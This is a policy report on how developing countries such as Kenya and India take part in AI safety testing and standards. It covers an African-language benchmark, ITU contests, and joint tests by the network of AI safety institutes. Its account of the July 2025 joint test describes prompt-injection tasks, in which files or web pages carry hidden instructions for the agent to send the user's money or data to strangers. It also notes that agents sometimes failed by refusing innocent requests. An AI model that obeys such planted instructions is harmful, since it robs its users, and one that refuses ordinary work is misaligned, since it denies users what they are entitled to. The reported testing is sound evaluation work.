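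The agenda test is harder to judge. Testers were starting to pay more attention to African languages in 2026, but *TukaBench* came out before the GSMA benchmark, so the trend can't be credited to the contest. *AfriGuard* (2026), a dataset released in October, reports that its safety categories emphasise risks that are common in African governments' AI policy papers and rare in existing benchmarks. This is a more direct attempt to change what testers look for than the GSMA contest, which gave entrants a fixed list of categories to fill.

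The benchmark's most likely first users are the developers of the models that failed. On 24 July, five days before the release, GSMA, Zindi and the governments of Benin, Kenya, Namibia, Nigeria and Togo launched ATLAS Umoja AI, a project to build AI in African languages. Its partners include Pawa AI and Awarri, which worked on two of the contest's models. GSMA's announcement (2026) doesn't mention the benchmark. If the project adopted it as a test that new models had to pass, five governments would back a common requirement, and foreign companies that wanted to join would have a reason to run it.

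The licence would allow this, since anyone may use the data, including for profit, as long as they publish any adapted version under the same terms. But open prompts become less useful as tests sooner than secret ones like those of MLCommons, and in these announcements GSMA has not committed to paying for a second round.

Mustafa and Wu found that benchmarks for languages with little digital text often need several institutions and external funding. GSMA's interests overlap with those of African users, since its members want to sell services that work in local languages. But its members also deploy AI themselves, and a sponsor that chooses which models to test can leave out the ones its members buy. There is no evidence that GSMA did this.

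### The ITU's competitions

Since 2020 ITU has run a contest with a closer link to standards, the AI/ML (machine learning) in 5G Challenge. Entrants work on engineering problems from telecom networks, such as predicting traffic or cutting the energy that masts use. More than 1,300 people from 62 countries took part in the first year, according to ITU (2020). Organisations in nine countries, four of them developing (Brazil, China, India and Turkey), set the 23 problems. By 2024 ITU had added contests on mapping, very small devices, climate and fusion energy, and the total had passed 8,000 entrants from more than 100 countries. ITU's *Crowdsourcing AI and Machine Learning solutions for SDGs* (2024) lists India, the United States, China and Nigeria as the largest sources of entrants.

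African participation has been strong. According to AI for Good, ITU's events programme, a 2024 contest on energy use in mobile networks attracted entrants from 86 countries, 33 of them African. The IETF is also open to anyone but attracts few Africans. An online contest has no travel costs or membership fee, requires learning little procedure, and gives students something for their CVs. In ITU's surveys, most entrants said they took part mainly to improve their skills.

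Some of this work reached ITU's standards, though it is hard to say how much. ITU reports that entrants' submissions helped improve drafts in two focus groups, temporary ITU-T groups that prepare material for a study group. Study groups then turned the drafts into standards. ITU's two examples are the Y.3172 series on machine learning in networks and Y.3061 on autonomous networks, which largely run themselves.

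The first example is weak. ITU approved Y.3172 in 2019, before the contest existed, and the first contest was about applying it, so entrants can only have influenced later texts in the series. Y.3061 is a more convincing example. The focus group on autonomous networks ran its own contest, the Build-a-thon, in which teams built working demonstrations of the group's ideas. ITU says the group used some of the entries in documents that became the basis for Y.3061.

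WINEST, a student research group at the Federal University of Technology in Minna, Nigeria, won the first Build-a-thon in 2021 with a design for allocating network capacity in an emergency. Twelve teams had registered. James Agajo, who works with the group, describes its record in *WINEST/Tech. Rangers Research Group*. The group came third in the next Build-a-thon, made more than three contributions to the focus group on machine learning, and presented papers at workshops of Study Group 13's regional group for Africa. Its members met every week to work on ITU's problems, despite unreliable power, poor internet connections and a lack of funds.

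This is the best evidence that a contest can bring people from a developing country into the drafting of standards. ITU doesn't say which parts of Y.3061 came from which team, so outsiders can't tell whether the text includes any of WINEST's work. But the team continued to take part and wrote contributions, which most developing countries' delegations don't do.

The people who set the problem for the ITU contest were also writing the document and needed demonstrations, so a good entry went straight to them. An entrant with a wider proposal could also take it to the African regional group. GSMA and Zindi had no committee waiting to use the 4,216 prompts from their challenge. Lelapa AI's earlier contest on Zindi, to make InkubaLM smaller, had the same advantage as the ITU's because the company ran it to improve its own model and planned to use several of the best entries.

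ITU's contests also benefit ITU by promoting its existing standards. ITU asks entrants to relate their solutions to these standards, and one suggested judging criterion is how well they do so. Thousands of students have thus learned to build on ITU standards, which increases the standards' use more than it changes their content. None of the contests was about the safety of AI models.

### What a competition costs

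The prize money is small in both cases. The committee figure in the table is the earlier rough estimate for an expert whose employer pays $20,000 a year.

| Spending | Amount | What it produced or pays for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GSMA and Zindi prizes, 2026 | $5,000 | 4,216 test prompts |
| ITU prizes, 2020 to 2024 | CHF 127,731 | Awards to more than 300 people, and some material for standards |
| One expert in SC 42 for a year | $9,000 to $11,600 | Two plenaries, and drafting between them |

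The prize pool was about $1.20 for each prompt that Zindi kept, and a little over half the lowest estimate of what one expert's year in SC 42 costs. A bigger prize would not necessarily have attracted more people. A 2024 ITU contest on Zindi offered €6,000 and drew 472 people, of whom 131 were active, according to *Where to find challenge solutions?* (2024). Zindi counted 295 active entrants in the African contest, more than twice as many.

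These amounts leave out the organisers' staff, the computing for the judges and, above all, the entrants' time. If the 320 people who submitted prompts spent 20 hours each, they worked 6,400 hours, or about three and a half working years, worth about $70,000 at a salary of $20,000 a year. Only the top five places won money, so most entrants were paid nothing. A contest is cheap for the sponsor because its entrants bear most of the cost, much as employers do for committee experts.

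The prize also doesn't pay for anyone to follow up. When a working group asks what a prompt measures or wants to change a definition, someone has to answer, and contest winners have usually moved on. An expert can do that for years but may have no evidence to present. For about $15,000 in the first year, a country could pay for both a contest's prizes and an expert to take the results to SC 42.

The GSMA benchmark already exists, so a country using it would need to pay only for the expert. Uganda, Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where many people speak Swahili, are on the earlier list of SC 42's participating members, so they can appoint one. The expert should first run the 1,408 Swahili prompts on the leading chatbots. At the prices assumed earlier, running all 4,216 prompts would cost about $30 per chatbot, and Swahili speakers would also need time to read the answers.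 If the chatbots refused nearly everything, the country would need harder prompts. Otherwise, its expert would have evidence of a safety weakness in products sold by companies from other member countries.

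## Kenya, India and the network of government AI testers

No government tester is known to use the African benchmark, although governments now have AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced AI models and develop methods for doing so. Britain announced the first after hosting a summit on AI safety in November 2023. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, the European Union and ten countries agreed to connect such institutes in an international network, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024).

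### Ten members and no rules for joining

The network began work in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya had not signed the Seoul agreement and is the only developing country in the group. Its technology envoy, Philip Thigo, said the network would help avoid "fragmented governance that could hold back innovation", according to KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*.

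Any national standards body in ISO can choose to join a committee, but nobody has published a way to join this network. At its launch it had no formal procedure for deciding eligibility or making decisions, and *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) described it as more a gathering of separate bodies than a body of its own. The launch announcement called its ten members "initial", but in July 2026 the list in UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) had the same ten names. In practice, a country probably gets in when the existing members want it to join.

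Since late 2025 the network has been called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), and its members say they have refocused on the science of testing. A launch fact sheet from NIST, the US standards institute, listed "advancing global inclusion and information sharing" as one of the network's four original priorities. The United States was the first chair, and Britain coordinates the network in 2026. In February 2026 NIST said it would use the network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests", along with sound measurement (NIST (2026)).

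### Three joint tests

Members have published three joint testing exercises, in which several institutes test the same models and compare methods. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) used the reports to record what each institute did. They had found no later exercise by October 2026.

| Exercise | Leaders | What they tested | Kenya's recorded part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
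| November 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | One open model on three benchmarks, one of them in 14 languages | None |
| February 2025 | Singapore and Japan, with the UK for cybersecurity | Whether two open models gave harmful answers in ten languages | Checked the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis of them |
| July 2025 | Singapore, with the UK for cybersecurity | Whether AI agents leaked information, committed fraud or could carry out cyberattacks | Wrote ten fraud tasks, translated and checked the Kiswahili version, and helped analyse the cybersecurity results |

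The third exercise is the most relevant to current AI because it tested agents, which can take actions through software tools as well as answer questions. According to *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), for the part on leaks and fraud the institutes took 156 tasks, mostly from public benchmarks. They rewrote many of them so that the agent had to act, for example by turning a question about how to do something into an instruction to do it. They translated the tasks from English into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. They also wrote simulated tools, so that an agent could appear to send money or read a file without any real effect.

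The tasks came in three kinds. Some asked for something plainly harmful, such as finding a fake passport, and the agent passed if it refused. In others, the request was innocent, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money or data to a stranger. The rest were innocent but risky requests, such as posting some tweets, one of which contained a password.

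The agents were two unnamed models, a large one with private weights and a smaller open one. Two other models, along with people who spoke the language, then judged the full record of what each agent had done.

The larger model passed between 33 and 57 percent of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one between 14 and 35 percent. The models did not do consistently better in English. An agent could also fail a task by refusing an innocent request or not completing it, so a low score can reflect incompetence as well as unsafe behaviour. Each model did each task only once per language. With 156 tasks, a pass rate of 40 percent has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, and many of the differences between languages fall within it. The institutes said they were studying methods more than models.

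Their most useful finding about methods was how often the AI judges disagreed with the human reviewers. The better judge disagreed on 15 to 36 percent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 percent. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the AI judges were usually more lenient than the humans. One of the AI judges officially supported only English. A tester who relied on such a judge in Kiswahili would probably overestimate an agent's safety, and would need Kiswahili speakers to discover the mistake.

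### What Kenya controlled

Kenya's tasks dealt with fraud, including impersonation and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money), and made up about an eighth of the fraud tasks. Kenya and France were the only members outside the two leaders to contribute new tasks, and the report lists Kenyan staff as co-authors. By the text test, this is a small success, and it is easier to verify than anything a developing country has done in SC 42.

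Singapore, however, ran Kenya's tasks on its own testing platform, Moonshot, and wrote the instructions for scoring them. Adan and colleagues distinguish between supplying content and setting the framework, which covers what counts as harm, how to score it and how to analyse the results. Kenya's role in content grew between the second and third exercises, but it had little say over the framework. Their counts for the three exercises are:

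| Institute | Exercises with a recorded role | Led | Ran models | Led or designed new parts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Australia | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| France | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Japan | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| United States | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| South Korea | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| EU | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Kenya | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

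Canada is rich and also has no record of running models, which complicates any explanation based on national income. It is also unclear from the reports whether Kenya and Canada chose this division of work, and the reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's.

Cost seems unlikely to be the whole explanation. If an agent uses 20,000 tokens per task, running the 156 Kiswahili tasks on one commercial model would cost less than $50 at the price assumed earlier of $15 per million tokens. Testing an agent's hacking skills would cost more, as would running a large open model on one's own computers. Still, Adan and colleagues found African teams doing serious work with modest equipment. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, used about 20 hours of high-end computing, paid for by a foundation, to study how much speech data African languages need. South African universities,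 mainly using their own computers, built a collection of more than 115,000 tweets for testing how well models detect sentiment.

Only these two of the study's twelve teams controlled both the design and the resources, and the researchers rated only them highly independent. Others depended on free credits from the companies whose models they were testing, which the companies could withdraw. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but no publicly documented dedicated computing. Adan and colleagues recommend letting every participant in a joint test access the models directly and lead at least one part, including its scoring. For Kenya, that could mean running the whole fraud section in Kiswahili, which seems feasible.

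### India outside the network

India attended the Seoul summit but is not a member of the network. The network has tested models in Telugu and Hindi without an Indian institute taking part. These were among the languages in which the AI judges did worst, so Indian reviewers could have contributed.

India's government announced an AI safety institute in January 2025. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), published that November, assigned it technical validation and safety research. A government summary from February 2026, PIB's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), still listed the institute among the bodies the guidelines recommended setting up. An opinion article that October, Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), warned that if India waits, others will decide what AI safety means for the developing world. India evidently does not yet have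 the kind of government tester that Britain and Singapore have.

It is unclear whether India has tried to join the network, but relations are good enough that members planned to meet at the AI summit India hosted in New Delhi in February 2026. Indian officials mostly talk about a wider forum. Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026) reports that in October the chief operating officer of the IndiaAI Mission, the government's AI programme, called for broader consultation on AI safety rules. It also quotes a professor at IIT Jodhpur on the lack of Indian benchmarks, which India could develop without being invited to join the network.

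India has also sought access to AI models on its own. In July it was negotiating with the United States to join Project Glasswing, a programme run by the AI company Anthropic, so that it could test the security of its critical digital infrastructure, according to IANS's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026). A seat in SC 42 does not give a country the right to use an unreleased model and, as far as anyone has published, membership of the network does not either. The company that built the model decides who can use it, sometimes with its government. A large country can bargain for access directly, but Kenya has less to offer.

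### Leaving the frontier to faster groups

Whether India's absence from the network matters depends on where the methods for testing the most advanced models are developed. One argument is that this happens in the institutes and industry groups, and that ISO should not try to compete with them. For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (2025), an Oxford study, Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards about bias in large language models. The experts respected the formal standards bodies' procedures and reputation but thought the bodies were too slow for new problems. They also said several leading AI companies, including OpenAI, were largely absent from standards committees.

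Roberts and Ziosi conclude that ISO and similar bodies should standardise settled, "trailing-edge" matters such as management procedures, while faster partners write the detailed technical specifications for "leading-edge" ones. An ISO standard might require a company to test its model at certain stages, and an MLCommons benchmark would supply the test. Fort had reached a similar division by different reasoning, rating a small group of rich countries high on expertise and low on legitimacy.

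The pace of AI makes this argument stronger. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that AI time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. Roberts and Ziosi give ISO's development times as 18, 24 or 36 months, and the World Bank's average for information technology standards is 2.3 years. The table shows how far time horizons would grow while a text was being written, if METR's trend continued:

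| Time spent on the text | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 months (the network's first guidance, from its December 2025 talks to publication) | 1.9 | About 4 times |
| 18 months (ISO's shortest schedule) | 5 | 32 times |
| 2.3 years (average information technology standard) | 7.7 | About 200 times |
| 36 months (ISO's longest schedule) | 10 | About 1,000 times |

The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's tasks. Two hundred times that is more than two and a half years of full-time work. If a committee started writing a test for day-long tasks today, then by the time it was published, models could be doing jobs too long for testers to give to a human for comparison.

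The trend may not last that long, and the comparison exaggerates the problem for many standards. A rule that a company must name someone responsible for its AI system does not go out of date when the system improves, and neither does the advice to check an AI judge against human reviewers. Lists of tasks and scoring thresholds go out of date quickly, as benchmarks do, but standards can leave them out.

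The network is also slower than the argument implies. Its first guidance document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), came out in July 2026, 20 months after the launch. It covers automatically scored tests, mainly of what a model can do, and is written for evaluators using existing tests. It leaves out agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and tests of how likely a model is to misbehave, all of which are closer to the frontier than multiple-choice exams. Members plan to turn to agents next, a year after they tested them together.

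The guidance builds mostly on an American draft, NIST AI 800-2, so, as at ISO, the country that arrived with a text had the advantage. It also points readers to two pieces of testing software, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot. A new evaluator in Dhaka who followed it would probably start with tools and habits from the institutes that led the joint tests. Adoption of their methods gives those institutes influence without a vote, and this could matter more in practice than a clause in an ISO standard.

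In the document, the members leave open whether versions of a test that use less computing count as good practice. This question deserves more attention from poorer countries than it has probably received. If the members decide that only the full versions count, many evaluators in developing countries will not meet the standard, however good their work is. France's institute has published advice on testing with limited resources, which recommends starting with light tests and going further only if they find something. Kenya has an interest in getting that approach into the next document.

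### Who the small groups leave out

The network's members represent 35 of the 193 states in the United Nations, counting the EU's 27 countries. The other 158, including China, India, Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria, cannot vote on the network's guidance or formally object to it. At ISO, by contrast, even a country outside the committee can vote against a draft.

The network's guidance is not binding. Trade law gives force to international standards from recognised bodies, and the network does not claim to be one. Its advice becomes a rule only when a regulator, buyer or standards body adopts it, and a country could object then. But the cases of Office Open XML and 5G suggest that objecting to a finished text achieves less than helping to write it. By the time SC 42 took up the network's methods, testers and companies would already be using them.

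Waiting also does not settle some questions. Roberts and Ziosi use bias as their example, and one of their interviewees pointed out that a standard built on an American rule of thumb for fair hiring would be illegal to use in Britain. If two rich countries with similar legal traditions cannot share a definition of fairness, a definition chosen by a small group is unlikely to suit India, where bias often concerns caste. The group would still be choosing a definition if it left the matter to "technical" specifications.

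Staying in the formal committees does not guarantee being heard either. Interviewees told Roberts and Ziosi that members from the Global South, a loose term for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, often abstained because they had taken little part. One estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to feel comfortable in the process. Others said that large technology companies influence several votes by placing employees in several countries' committees at once. Wider participation had also slowed the work, because people who attended irregularly reopened nearly settled questions. This conflicts somewhat with the World Bank's figure of three days per extra country, though both can be true if the delay comes from irregular attendance rather than the number of countries.

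Adan and colleagues proposed a compromise in 2024 in which countries with established institutes would be core members with votes. Countries at an early stage would be associates, who could join working groups and use some shared resources but not vote. Others could contribute to particular projects as observers. They accepted that more members might make it harder to work on the most sensitive subjects, since some would have less expertise or weaker cybersecurity. The plan would at least have let India help check the Hindi results. It would also have put into writing that most developing countries have no vote, which may be one reason to leave the rules vague.

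Some researchers from the Global South are more hopeful, arguing that their countries can still shape outcomes through rules made in multilateral bodies and evidence gathered at home. The network's record gives some support to the claim about evidence. In February 2026, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed eight points on which members agreed. One was that evaluations should consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards may work differently from place to place. Japan, France and South Korea had the same interest in that point as Kenya, so it cannot be credited to Kenya alone. But results in Kiswahili were part of the evidence behind it, and in the second exercise the two models' results in Kiswahili differed by as much as 31 percentage points.

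Local evidence can also expose a mistake in someone else's test. Researchers at Qhala, a Kenyan company, criticised HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark for medical answers, for neglecting tropical diseases and assuming Western clinical practice. They proposed an alternative based on clinical guidelines, including Kenya's and South Africa's, but did not build it. A critique like this costs little, but even if it is right, OpenAI can ignore it unless a large buyer adopts the alternative.

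### Coalitions among developing countries

The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new multilateral forum, first met in Geneva in July 2026. India's minister of state for external affairs, Kirti Vardhan Singh, said there that the discussion belonged at the UN and called the Dialogue "a deciding forum", according to IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026). He added that the Global South must close its capacity gaps before it can participate meaningfully. The session on safe and trustworthy AI lasted just under three hours, according to the recording of the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*. Before the meeting, NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) warned against two days of scripted national statements and suggested using the time before the Dialogue's second session, planned for May 2027,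 to prepare more detailed proposals.

The Dialogue could give countries a place to demand tests, though it is not set up to write them. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) found that participants in that summer's AI meetings generally agreed that independent evaluation is needed beyond the AI safety institutes. That is close to what Adan and colleagues want. Brookings also reported that China hopes to build alternative institutions for governing AI, so developing countries may soon have to choose which forums to work through, as well as what to support within them.

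A Global South network launched in New Delhi in February 2026, the month of India's summit, and Southeast Asian governments have an ASEAN AI Safety Network. By early December 2026, neither these two networks nor the Global Dialogue was publicly known to have produced a test method or a standard. All three are young, and the testers' network took 20 months to produce its first guidance, even with far better funded institutes to draw on.

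According to a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, the Global South is unlikely to act as one bloc, and the record so far supports this. Brazil abstained on India's and China's proposals in SC 42, and developing countries split over Microsoft's format. India was seeking privileged access to an American company's model the same week it spoke for the Global South in Geneva. That isn't inconsistent, but a country that can get access for itself has less reason to insist on access for everyone.

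Regional groups look more practical, because their members share languages, buyers and sometimes regulators. The 2024 proposal for the testers' network mentioned regional institutes as a way to represent many countries without each building its own. ASEAN is best placed to try this. Singapore belongs to both networks, has led all three joint tests, the second of which included Malay, and already has software that could run Malay, Indonesian or Vietnamese tasks. Indonesia and Vietnam could supply tasks and reviewers, as Kenya did, but Singapore would control their work as it did Kenya's unless they also ran some of the tests and set some of the scoring rules.
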